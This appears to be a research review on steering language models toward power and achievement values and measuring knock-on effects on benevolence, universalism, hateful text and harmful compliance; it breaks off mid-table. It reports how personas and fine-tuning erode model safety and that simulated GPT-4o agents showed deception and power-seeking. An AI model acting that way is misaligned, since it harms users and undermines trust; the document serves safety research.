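# Steering language models toward power and achievement: effects on benevolence, universalism and harmful behavior

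## Schwartz's circle of values and what it predicts for a steered model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, express values in the text they produce, and developers can deliberately change those values. One reason to do so is personalization. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers' and companies' interest in models that reflect an individual's values and opinions. Many researchers describe these values using a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten basic human values in a circle, in which neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism, which both concern the welfare of others.

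If the same arrangement holds inside a language model, steering the model toward power and achievement should weaken its concern for others. This may make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning, but few have tested all of it in the same model.

### The ten values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. People everywhere recognize the same ten, he argues, and differ in how they rank them. The ten fall into four groups:

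- Self-enhancement contains power (status, and control over people and resources) and achievement (personal success, shown through competence that meets social standards).
- Self-transcendence contains benevolence (the welfare of people one deals with often) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature).
- Openness to change contains self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (excitement and novelty). Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between this group and self-enhancement.
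- Conservation contains security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion).

Schwartz explains the conflict between self-enhancement and self-transcendence by the consequences of acting on these values. Pursuing personal success often interferes with helping people who need it. Pursuing success is compatible with pursuing power, because success tends to bring position and authority, which make further success easier.

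In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones and gave further reasons for their order. Values differ in whether they concern outcomes for oneself or for other people, and in whether they protect the self against threat and anxiety or express growth. Power is personal and self-protective, so it differs on both counts from universalism, which is social and growth-oriented. Schwartz and colleagues put achievement on the border between self-protection and growth, since people may seek success to gain admiration and power or to confirm what they can do.

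### A map of differences between people

Researchers built the circle by asking many people how important various goals were to them, calculating which ratings were correlated across people, and mapping correlated items close together. For the 2012 revision, Schwartz and colleagues examined such maps for 344 samples from 83 countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) later tested a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and across the groups the 19 values came out in the order the theory predicts.

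This work shows that people who give power a high priority tend to give universalism a low one. Because none of it involved changing anyone's values, it does not show how making power more important to one person would affect the priority that person gives universalism.

Schwartz's explanation of the conflict does not automatically carry over to models either. It concerns people who must choose between actions, whereas a language model filling in a questionnaire can give every item the top rating. The model might still reproduce the human pattern, because it learned from text that people wrote. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave a standard values questionnaire to six models from 2023 and 2024. With plain instructions, the answers did not show human-like correlations between values. When the researchers told the models to answer as a person with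 one stated priority, the correlations came close to the human ones. Models can therefore reproduce the circle under some conditions, and each steering method needs its own test.

Even among people, the opposition concerns relative priorities and can disappear from raw ratings. Seddig and Davidov (2018), in *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior*, analyzed answers from 1,810 young adults in Duisburg, Germany. Power and universalism were negatively correlated (−0.27), as expected, but power and benevolence were almost uncorrelated (0.03), and achievement and benevolence were positively correlated (0.50). They point out that people find all of these values desirable, which leaves little room for negative correlations.

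For this reason, researchers usually center the ratings by subtracting a respondent's average rating from each one, which shows the relative priority of each value. Rozen and colleagues do the same with models. But centering can create an apparent loss of concern for others. Suppose a model rates all 19 values at 3, and steering raises one of them, control over people, to 6. The model's average rises by 3/19, or about 0.16, so every other centered score falls by that amount. This includes the scores for benevolence and universalism, even though the model's ratings of them have not changed. A small drop in centered self-transcendence scores is therefore weak evidence that steering changed how the model rates those values.

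### A worked example on the 20-value circle

Recent model studies turn the circle into numbers. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, who compare it with directions inside models, use 20 values: the 19 narrower ones and "universalism: objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. With 20 values spaced evenly around 360 degrees, neighbors are 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them:

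similarity = cos(18° × *d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps between the two values, counted the shorter way around the circle, so it never exceeds 10. The result ranges from 1 for identical values to −1 for exact opposites, and is 0 for values at a right angle.

In the list that Abootorabi and colleagues use, achievement comes fifth, power (dominance) sixth and benevolence (caring) sixteenth. Dominance means control over people, and caring means devotion to the members of one's own group. Dominance and achievement are one step apart, and the cosine of 18 degrees is about 0.95. Dominance and caring are ten steps apart, and the cosine of 180 degrees is −1. The same arithmetic gives a prediction for every other value:

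| Value | Similarity to power (dominance) | Similarity to achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Power (resources) | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Security (personal) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Conformity (rules) | −0.31 | −0.59 |
| Benevolence (dependability) | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Benevolence (caring) | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| Universalism (concern for equality and justice) | −0.95 | −0.81 |
| Universalism (nature) | −0.81 | −0.59 |
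| Universalism (tolerance) | −0.59 | −0.31 |
| Universalism (objectivity) | −0.31 | 0.00 |

The table supports a more specific prediction than a general fall in self-transcendence. Steering toward dominance should greatly reduce the model's concern for justice and have a smaller effect on its tolerance. Steering toward achievement should leave its objectivity unchanged. A single average for universalism would hide these differences.

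The decimals are more precise than the theory supports. Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory fixes only the order of the values, although drawings of the circle space them evenly. Schwartz and colleagues add that the values drawn farthest apart are not always the ones that conflict most. Abootorabi and colleagues call the circle idealized and do not expect a perfect fit.

The order is not entirely settled either. On the wheel in Webis' *ValueEval'23 Demo*, an online tool that detects values in arguments, caring and dependability have swapped places, which puts dominance and caring nine steps apart, with a similarity of −0.95. Schwartz and Cieciuch list universalism next to humility, and benevolence next to self-direction. With 19 evenly spaced values in that order, dominance and caring are seven steps apart, and their similarity is only about −0.68. The similarity is negative in all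 three versions, so it is reasonable to predict that caring will fall. Whether it is predicted to fall further than any other value depends on which version a researcher picks.

The cosine also doesn't predict the size of the changes. Even with a similarity of −1, a three-point rise in power may not bring a three-point drop in caring.

### Three ways to steer and three things to measure

Steering here means any deliberate push of a model toward a value. The simplest method is prompting. Rozen and colleagues, for example, add a line telling the model to answer as a person who puts a given value first. The effect lasts as long as the instruction remains in the conversation.

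Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples. This changes its weights, so the effect persists without any instruction. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models to match chosen value profiles, which are sets of scores for how important each value is to a person or model.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text, without changing its weights. In the basic method, researchers feed the model pairs of answers, one that expresses the target value and one that does not, and average the difference in activations. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations as it generates new text. A larger multiple steers the model more strongly, but Abootorabi and colleagues note that steering too strongly degrades the output.

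Researchers can measure the effects of steering in three ways. First, they can give the model a questionnaire, such as the one Rozen and colleagues used. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of the 19 values, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to itself. Second, they can have people or software label the values in text that the model writes freely, such as arguments or advice. Third, they can test for harmful compliance, which means that the model carries out a harmful request instead of refusing it. Choi and colleagues, for instance, give models several hundred harmful instructions, including a request for ways to manipulate others for personal gain, and have another model judge the replies.

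These measurements may not agree. A model could describe itself as ruthless on a questionnaire and still refuse to help with a fraud, or describe itself as kind and then write a fraudulent letter.

### From a value shift to harmful behavior

The argument that connects the circle to safety has three links:

1. Steering raises self-enhancement.
2. Self-transcendence falls as a result.
3. Harmful compliance rises.

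Each step in this prediction can fail separately. A prompt may leave the model's answers unchanged, or raise power but not achievement. If self-enhancement does rise, the spillover (changes in values the researchers did not target) may affect security or conformity but not benevolence. A model whose concern for others has dropped may still refuse harmful requests, because its developers trained it to refuse them whatever values it expresses.

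Harmful compliance can also rise for reasons unrelated to values. Choi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can make a model more harmful. An experiment that fine-tunes a model toward power and finds more harm therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on something else, to check whether fine-tuning itself caused the increase.

The circle could give warning of harm in two ways, through forecasts and through indicators. A forecast is a prediction made before steering, based on what is already known about how values relate. For example, a developer who plans to raise power might predict from the circle that caring will fall, and from human studies that harmful compliance will rise. An indicator is a value shift measured in the steered model and treated as a sign that harmful behavior has risen or will rise.

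Schwartz's circle may forecast value shifts poorly even if value scores are a good indicator of harmful behavior, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a developer might steer a model toward stimulation and find that universalism drops and harmful compliance rises. Stimulation and universalism are only a moderate distance apart on the circle, so the circle would not have predicted the drop, but a questionnaire would have detected it. In another case, universalism might fall as the circle implies while the model refuses every harmful request as before. The forecast would then be correct, but the drop in universalism would be a false alarm about harm. Researchers need to write a forecast down before they see the results in order to test it. Testing the indicator requires value scores and harm scores from the same models, and enough models to see whether the two move together.

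### What human studies say about values and violence

Research on people, mostly adolescents and young adults, gives some support for a link from values to harmful behavior. Seddig and Davidov used data from a long-running study of crime in Duisburg. Participants rated 21 statements about values at age 22. At 22 and again at 24, they reported whether they had hit, robbed or snatched a bag from anyone in the past year. They also rated how harmful assault, intimidation and robbery are, as a measure of their attitudes toward violence.

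| Value | Correlation with approval of violence | Correlation with violent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Benevolence | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Tradition and conformity | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Security | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Stimulation | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Power | 0.23 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Achievement | −0.07 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Violence was more clearly associated with low universalism than with high power. Seddig and Davidov estimated how much of each association was mediated by attitudes toward violence. For power, the direct association with violent behavior was not significant (0.09 in standardized units). The indirect association was significant but small (0.06). People who valued power highly saw violence as less harmful, and people who saw it as less harmful committed more of it. For universalism, the direct association was −0.15 and the indirect one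 −0.10. Choi and colleagues cite this study for a positive association between power and violence, which the data support firmly for attitudes but only weakly for behavior.

If models resemble these young adults, a measured fall in universalism would be a better indicator of harm than a measured rise in power.

The estimates are uncertain because only 33 participants reported a violent act at age 22 and only 25 at age 24. But other studies that Seddig and Davidov review point in a similar direction. In the Bahamas, adolescents who placed more value on power and hedonism reported more fighting. Among Italian pupils, physically harmful behavior was associated with higher self-enhancement and openness to change, and with lower self-transcendence and conservation. Research on Israeli adolescents found the same pattern for aggression when classmates named the aggressive ones, so that result does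 not depend on people's willingness to admit to violence.

Other research on Arab and Jewish adolescents in Israel linked power to more violence or bullying, and universalism and conformity to less. ISRAEL21c, a news site, describes one such study of 907 pupils in 33 schools, by Ariel Knafo and other researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In a survey of two other groups of German city residents, however, hedonism and stimulation were the values associated with delinquency. Choi and colleagues also point to work on values and white-collar crime, which may be closer than street violence to the harms a chatbot can assist with.

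All of this evidence is correlational. Seddig and Davidov measured values only once, and they warn that committing violence may also change people's values as they grow used to it. Going from a young man who robs someone to a model that explains how to do it is also a large extrapolation, because the model acts on another person's wish and its refusals come from training that has no close human counterpart.

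### Why achievement may differ from power

Schwartz derives a rule from the circle that neighboring values should relate to any behavior in similar ways, with correlations falling steadily around the circle from the most positive to the most negative. In the Duisburg data, power and achievement were close neighbors, with a correlation of 0.82, but power correlated with approval of violence and achievement correlated very slightly with disapproval. The rule also failed for stimulation, which had the most positive correlation with violence, and universalism, which had the most negative, although only self-direction separates them on the circle.

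Seddig and Davidov had expected achievement to have no effect because two influences might cancel out. Violence can help people fulfill their ambitions, but achievement means success by social standards, and those standards condemn violence, so most people who want recognized success have a reason to avoid it. Pursuing power doesn't require such approval. Schwartz makes a related distinction between the two values. Both concern social esteem, but achievement depends on performing well in concrete situations, while power is about gaining or keeping a dominant position.

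For a language model, the effect of achievement should then depend on whose standard of success applies. A model that strives for success has a reason to betray others in a game that awards points for betrayal. The same striving could make it more likely to refuse a dangerous request when refusing is part of doing the job well. Power and achievement therefore need separate forecasts instead of one for "self-enhancement" as a whole, and experiments that push a model toward both at once cannot show which caused the harm.

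## Prompting a model to value power

Two experiments show most directly what happens when a prompt tells a model that it values power. One measured how this instruction changed GPT-4o's other values (GPT-4o is a 2024 model from OpenAI). The other recorded how often the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote harmful text when given personas built on different values. Neither experiment measured both values and harm.

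### From naming a value to setting its strength

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether prompts could steer a model's values. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to each question. They expected answers to change more when the named value was the one the question measured. Unrelated values changed the answers more, so they concluded that this method could not steer the models to Schwartz's values. At about the same time, Rozen and colleagues obtained human-like answers by telling models to respond as a person with a stated priority. The results may differ because a value's name alone gives a model little indication of how to use it.

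Later prompts worked better. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a model to continue 1,000 everyday dialogues with a reply that aligns with a named value. When that value was power, a classifier detected it in 856 of the texts, compared with 616 under a neutral prompt. For achievement, the count rose from 535 to 925. Their overall score for all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are rough, because the classifier gave the correct label in only 55% of test cases for power and 64% for achievement. The model was also "uncensored", with no safety training to make it resist the instruction.

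Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used a fuller instruction that tells the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and then defines power. They tested seven models with one such prompt for each of the ten values. When they pooled the questionnaire answers, the values formed a circle in every model, and similarity to human data averaged between 0.74 and 0.87 out of 1, depending on the model. The prompts also affected answers about helping others, donating to charity and dividing money. Across these tests, the links between values and reported conduct correlated with those found in humans at an average of 0.59. None of the tests involved a harmful request.

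Prompts can also control how strongly a model expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to strongly value, slightly value, slightly reject or strongly reject something, and then asked them 500 questions. A judge model ranked each answer against texts of known intensity to give a score from −10 to 10. Scores changed most for Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4, with large drops in universalism and benevolence when the prompt rejected those values. Benevolence scores for Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 hardly changed, even under the strongest rejection. One prompt described a person who rejects the well-being of people close to them and asked whether to give money to charity or buy a luxury. Gemini kept the money, and Claude declined to play the role.

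Some of these prompts combined two values. When Kim and colleagues asked for two opposed values at once, such as power and universalism, the models tended to favor one at the expense of the other, as the circle implies.

Their refusal data suggest why spillover from power matters for safety. Models refused most often when told to strongly reject a value, and seldom when told to hold one. If an instruction to value power also lowers benevolence, it could therefore make a model less caring without triggering the refusals that a direct instruction to stop caring would.

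### The effect on GPT-4o's other values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured this spillover with a test built from realistic conversations. They collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, which made 520 items. An average of 46 people rated each reply from 1 to 6 for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire.

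A reply counts toward power only if people's power scores correlate at least 0.3 with how strongly they identified with the reply. Annotators therefore don't have to guess which value a text expresses. To test a model, Han and colleagues have it rate the same replies on the same scale, using six versions of the instructions. They average the ratings for each value and center the scores.

In the steering experiment, GPT-4o received a short profile stating that it values power, followed by Schwartz's definition of power. This was repeated for each of the other nine values. The table shows how far two of these profiles moved each score from the unsteered model's.

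| Value measured | Steered toward power | Steered toward achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| Achievement | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Stimulation | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Self-direction | −0.28 | +0.63 |
| Universalism | −1.10 | −0.67 |
| Benevolence | −0.86 | −0.07 |
| Tradition | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Conformity | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Security | +0.47 | +0.29 |

Steering toward power lowered universalism twice as much as it raised power. Centering cannot explain the drop in universalism, because it subtracts the same amount from every score, and universalism fell 0.92 points more than hedonism. Achievement and security also rose, which fits the circle of values, where both are near power. Some of the match with the circle may come from the test itself, since one reply can count toward several values and neighboring values may share items.

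The achievement prompt, by contrast, raised self-direction more than three times as much as achievement, and lowered universalism while leaving benevolence almost unchanged. A forecast based on the circle would have been broadly right about the power prompt, but it would have wrongly predicted that the achievement prompt would lower benevolence the most, because benevolence is directly opposite achievement on the circle.

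Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 plain demographic profiles, each stating a single fact such as an age group, a religion or a level of education. All 25 lowered its benevolence score, by 0.45 on average, and 24 lowered its universalism score, by 0.34 on average across all 25. Telling GPT-4o that it has a master's degree lowered benevolence by 0.50 points. Almost any profile might therefore have produced about half of the fall in benevolence under the power prompt and about a third of the fall in universalism. The achievement prompt lowered benevolence less than any of the demographic profiles did.

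This comparison is imperfect, because profiles that stressed security or conformity barely changed benevolence. But a profile that stressed hedonism lowered it by 0.89, slightly more than power did. The drop in universalism is better evidence of an effect specific to power, because it was the largest change any of the ten value profiles caused. Still, this result comes from one model and one wording, without a stated margin of error.

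### How often value-based personas led to harmful text

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, searched for personas that make a model write harmful text about ordinary controversial topics. Their procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 turned a topic from an online debate site into a statement that people could agree or disagree with, and chose the Schwartz value most relevant to it.
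2. It wrote a short persona that embodied this value, and a second persona that took the opposite position.
3. GPT-4o-mini responded to the statement three times: once without a persona and once with each of the two.
4. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge, and scored each response for its stance, its faithfulness to the persona and its harmfulness.
5. If no response was harmful, GPT-4.1 rewrote the statement to be more divisive or the personas to be more extreme, and the cycle began again. It stopped at a harmful response, when progress stalled or at a fixed limit.

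The judge counted a response as harmful if it violated a set of global citizenship principles drawn from UNESCO and encouraged discrimination, hatred, exclusion, dehumanization or disregard for human dignity. The harm was in the opinions the model expressed rather than in harmful compliance, since nobody asked it for help with a fraud or an attack.

The rewriting could produce a persona that went well beyond a simple statement of values. In one example, which started from a news story, the final persona was a paramilitary leader who regarded any hesitation to crush urban disorder as treason. With this persona, GPT-4o-mini produced text calling for overwhelming force in response to crime and visible homelessness in Washington.

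Shen and colleagues recorded which value the initial persona represented and how often the search produced a harmful response. The table below adds totals for Schwartz's groups. The totals leave out hedonism because it lies between two groups. The table also gives 95% intervals, calculated from the counts assuming the samples are independent.

| Value or group of the initial persona | Harmful samples | All samples | Rate | 95% interval |
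|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 55 | 76 | 72.4% | 61–81% |
| Achievement | 72 | 172 | 41.9% | 35–49% |
| Benevolence | 27 | 61 | 44.3% | 33–57% |
| Universalism | 305 | 807 | 37.8% | 35–41% |
| *Self-enhancement* | 127 | 248 | 51% | 45–57% |
| *Self-transcendence* | 332 | 868 | 38% | 35–42% |
| *Conservation* | 806 | 1,463 | 55% | 53–58% |
| *Openness to change* | 190 | 483 | 39% | 35–44% |

Self-enhancement personas led to harm more often than self-transcendence personas, by 13 percentage points. Power accounts for most of this gap. Its harm rate was 30 points higher than achievement's, with a plausible range of about 18 to 43 points even with only 76 power samples. Achievement had a slightly lower harm rate than benevolence, but the samples are too small to rank the two, as the true rate for achievement could be anywhere from 17 points lower to 12 points higher.

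The opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence also leaves out conservation, the group with the most harm. Conservation personas had a higher rate of harm than self-enhancement personas, mainly because of tradition, which had a rate of 60%. Tradition accounted for 415 harmful samples and power for 55, so a developer who watched only for rising power would have overlooked most of the harm in this experiment.

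The rates do not isolate the effect of a persona's values. GPT-4.1 chose the value to suit the topic, so power personas and universalism personas argued about different things, and some topics may lead to hateful replies whatever the persona. A sample also counted as harmful if any of its three responses was harmful, so the harmful response in a "power" sample could have come from the opposite persona or from the model with no persona.

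The definition of harm also overlaps heavily with universalism, because it uses UNESCO principles that include human rights, respect for diversity and care for the common good. A response that expresses low universalism is therefore more likely to count as harmful by definition. This makes the low rate of harmful responses for universalism personas less informative than it looks. A test based on requests for fraud or violence would be more independent.

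The harm labels are fairly reliable. Three human annotators agreed with 93% of the "harmful" labels in a sample of 60 responses. They also considered 24% of the persona responses labeled safe to be harmful, so the true rates of harm may be higher. Personas can clearly make responses more harmful. When Shen and colleagues gave five open models the topics and personas that the search had produced, average harm scores were between 0.42 and 0.65, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 without the persona.

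### Power in a community of agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring values and conduct together. It simulates communities of 25 agents, all run by GPT-4o. Each day, each agent chooses one of three factories to work in and shares its output with the other workers there. Agents can also send messages, give resources away or attack each other, and those that run out of resources drop out of the population. The researchers used prompts to stress or remove one value at a time, and checked with questionnaires that the agents' expressed values had shifted.

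Prompting every agent to value power kept the population low throughout the simulation, and removing benevolence made it collapse quickly. Outcomes changed abruptly once about 25% of agents lacked benevolence or about 75% had the power prompt. Zhang and colleagues also report that when they altered the values that mattered most to the community, individual agents showed deception and power-seeking.

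Losing concern for others did more damage here than gaining a desire for power. This resembles the human data from Duisburg, where violence was more closely associated with low universalism than with a high value placed on power. However, a shrinking population in a game about scarce resources is a different kind of harm from helping a user hurt someone.

### Changed values or a role

A skeptic could object that these prompts do not change a model's values. GPT-4o may just be giving the answers it predicts a power-loving person would give. Its scores would then show only what it has learned about such people.

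*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper about whether models have feelings, distinguishes two meanings of role-play that also apply here. In the first, a prompt leads the model to take on a temporary role. In the second, the helpful assistant that developers train is itself a character the model plays. If the second view is right, unsteered GPT-4o is already playing a character, and the power prompt replaces it with a different one.

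Evidence suggests that prompting a model to play a role changes what it says more than what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models playing Darwin in 1882 denied knowing about DNA, but their internal representations of what is true barely changed. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely, changed those representations more. Values may not work the same way as beliefs, although *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds that prompted and unprompted values rely on partly different internal mechanisms.

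The distinction matters less to the people affected by a model's output, because a post that dehumanizes a minority does the same damage whether its writer was sincere or acting. Models also tend to stay in role when the role requires them to do something wrong. When personas in the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026) called for this, characters run by five models complied in 79 to 87% of cases, and characters run by a GPT model in 64%.

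The objection applies more strongly to using value scores as an indicator of harm. If a developer writes "you value power" into a prompt and the model then scores high on power, the score mostly reflects the instruction. It may also be a weak predictor of conduct. *ANIMASK* found almost no relationship between how well a character represented its persona in interviews and how much the persona changed its decisions, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. A fall in universalism is more informative than a rise in power because the developer didn't ask for it, but it could also be part of the role.

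A role can also wear off. Kim and colleagues told two models at the start of a conversation to either strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. Both instructions had less effect as the conversation went on, and the effect of the instruction to reject benevolence faded slightly faster.

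## Llama-2 models trained on 154 value profiles

Choi and colleagues steered models by fine-tuning instead of prompting. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on each of 154 value profiles, then tested every copy on harmful requests. Theirs is one of the few studies that measured both values and harmful compliance in the same models.

Models trained toward power, a self-enhancement value, produced more hate speech but helped less with several other kinds of harm. Models trained toward universalism helped more with deception. These results do not fit the simple prediction that self-enhancement makes a model more harmful.

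### How the training works

Each profile scores the ten Schwartz values from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Fourteen profiles are extreme. Ten of these set one value to 6 and the other nine to 1, and four set all the values in one of Schwartz's groups to 6 and the rest to 1.

The other 140 profiles come from people who answered the European Social Survey. For each extreme profile, the researchers picked the ten survey profiles most similar to it by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Power therefore has 11 models, one trained on the extreme profile and ten trained on milder profiles from real people.

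The training procedure, called the Value Injection Method, comes from Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*. It uses a collection of more than 8,000 arguments about social issues, each labeled with the values it expresses, and has two stages:

1. **Argument generation.** The procedure looks up the profile's score for each value that an argument expresses and takes the lowest. If that score is at least 3, the model learns to produce the argument after the words "I would say". Otherwise, it learns to produce it after "I would not say".
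2. **Question answering.** The model reads an argument and learns to choose one of six answers, from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The correct answer is the profile's score for the value in the argument. A score of 5.2 becomes 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the other 20%.

Under the extreme power profile, the model learns to endorse only arguments labeled with power alone. An argument that expresses both power and security has a lowest score of 1, so the model learns to reject it. It also learns to reject every argument that expresses benevolence or universalism.

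### The training target imposes the opposition

The extreme power profile gives benevolence a target of 1, and both stages train the model toward that target. If benevolence falls in this model, the fall is therefore a trained result rather than a side effect of raising power. To find out whether raising power lowers benevolence, researchers would have to leave benevolence out of the training and measure it afterward.

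The extreme profiles don't follow the circle either. They set security, which is next to power on the circle, just as low as benevolence, which is opposite power. Across the 14 extreme profiles, power has the same weak negative correlation (−0.17) with every value except achievement. Its correlation with achievement is 0.42, because the self-enhancement profile raises both.

The survey profiles contain the opposition between power and universalism usually found in people. A model that reproduces this opposition has matched its training target, but this does not show that the two values are linked inside the model.

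### What the questionnaire check shows

Choi and colleagues checked the training by giving the models a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and comparing the scores with the targets. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.076 for the trained models and 0.108 when the researchers put the target scores in a prompt instead. If the rescaling covers the full range from 1 to 6, scores typically missed their targets by about 1.4 points with training and 1.6 with prompting. Training worked somewhat better than prompting, but many scores were still far from their targets.

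The questionnaire also favors this method, because the second training stage uses the same six answers. Kang and colleagues had earlier tested the two stages separately on the original Llama model, using 128 profiles. Question answering alone reduced the questionnaire error to 0.053, while argument generation alone left it at 0.182, hardly better than a prompt (0.189). The two stages together reduced it to 0.034.

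Training's advantage over prompting nearly disappeared when the models answered questions about whether they would behave as described in 500 everyday scenarios. The average error was 0.071 after both stages of training and 0.073 with a prompt. For power, the prompt gave a slightly lower error (0.030 against 0.035). Training can therefore improve a model's answers to a values questionnaire without a similar improvement in its answers about behavior.

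Choi and colleagues report only the average questionnaire error across all 154 models, so readers cannot tell whether the power models scored high on power or how low they scored on benevolence.

### Value training made the models more toxic on average

Before comparing individual values, the researchers tested whether value training made the models less safe in general, using two tests in which a model completes unfinished sentences. The first has 3,000 openings that tend to lead to toxic text. The model completes each one ten times, and an automatic detector scores each completion for toxicity. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or higher. The second test has 17,700 openings that mention demographic groups, and a classifier counts the completions that portray the group negatively.

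Neither test measures harmful compliance.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Negative completions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuned on instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuned on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt only | 17.7% | 16.3% |
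| Value training (average of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Value training nearly doubled the toxicity probability, a much larger increase than any other kind of training produced. On the test about groups, however, training on dialogue summaries had a worse effect than value training.

Toxic training data cannot easily explain the increase. When Choi and colleagues ran the same detector on the training arguments, only five scored above 50% and none above 70%.

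These averages are weak evidence about self-enhancement because they include models trained toward benevolence and universalism, and the researchers do not break down toxicity by profile. It is also unclear whether values caused the increase. Describing a profile in the prompt left toxicity almost unchanged, although it doubled the rate of negative completions about groups. The prompt may have expressed the values too weakly to affect toxicity, or training on arguments about divisive issues may make a model more toxic whatever values it learns. A control model trained on the same arguments, with "I would say" and "I would not say" assigned at random, would help separate these explanations.

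### Harmless training data can also reduce safety

Two recent studies show why controls like those in the table are needed. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions that also appears in the table. Qwen3-8B's safety score, assigned by a model that rates responses, fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

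To see why, they trained a copy of the model on harmful data and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. During the harmless training, the weights kept moving in that same direction. Safety fell only slightly at first, from 5.0 to 4.0, while the weights were moving fastest, and then collapsed after they had slowed. A short training run could therefore look safe when a slightly longer one would not.

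Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, describe the problem as forgetting. They trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on math problems, sentiment classification or code. After each kind of fine-tuning, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks reduced this increase. The best method mixed stored examples of harmful requests into the new training and trained the model to respond to them as it had before.

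*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training a model on values, even positive or neutral ones, can also make it less safe. Tests of power training therefore also need a comparison with models trained on other values.

In the Llama-2 experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data had inconsistent effects. Three of the four control datasets reduced toxicity to about a third of its original level or less, and the fourth left it about the same. All four increased negative completions about groups. Using only one control dataset would have given a misleading picture of the effect of fine-tuning itself.

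### Harmful compliance for each value

Choi and colleagues measured harmful compliance with two sets of requests. HEx-PHI has 30 harmful instructions in each of 11 categories. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harm rate is the share of replies that score 5. BeaverTails-Evaluation has 700 prompts in 14 overlapping categories, and GPT-4o marks each reply as safe or unsafe.

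The researchers then used linear regression to relate each model's harm rate to the value scores it was trained to have, rather than the scores it gave on the questionnaire. The regression therefore tests whether training targets predict harm, but it does not test whether measured value shifts do.

The table below lists the coefficients for the four values most relevant here. A positive number means models with a higher target for that value gave more harmful replies. One asterisk marks significance at the 5% level and two mark the 1% level. The paper's main figure includes only the 12 categories where at least one of the ten values had a significant coefficient.

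| Category | Power | Achievement | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HEx-PHI* | | | | |
| Adult content | −1.51 | −1.94* | −0.68 | 0.73 |
| Child abuse | −2.70** | −0.52 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Deception | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.66 | 2.45* |
| Illegal activity | −2.21* | −1.32 | −0.28 | 0.83 |
| Physical harm | −2.38* | −0.76 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| Political campaigning | −0.74 | −0.69 | −1.45 | 3.12** |
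| Privacy violation | −2.87* | −1.29 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Tailored financial advice | −1.32 | −0.68 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| *BeaverTails-Evaluation* | | | | |
| Discrimination | 1.29* | −0.40 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 1.50* | −1.17* | 0.16 | 0.64 |
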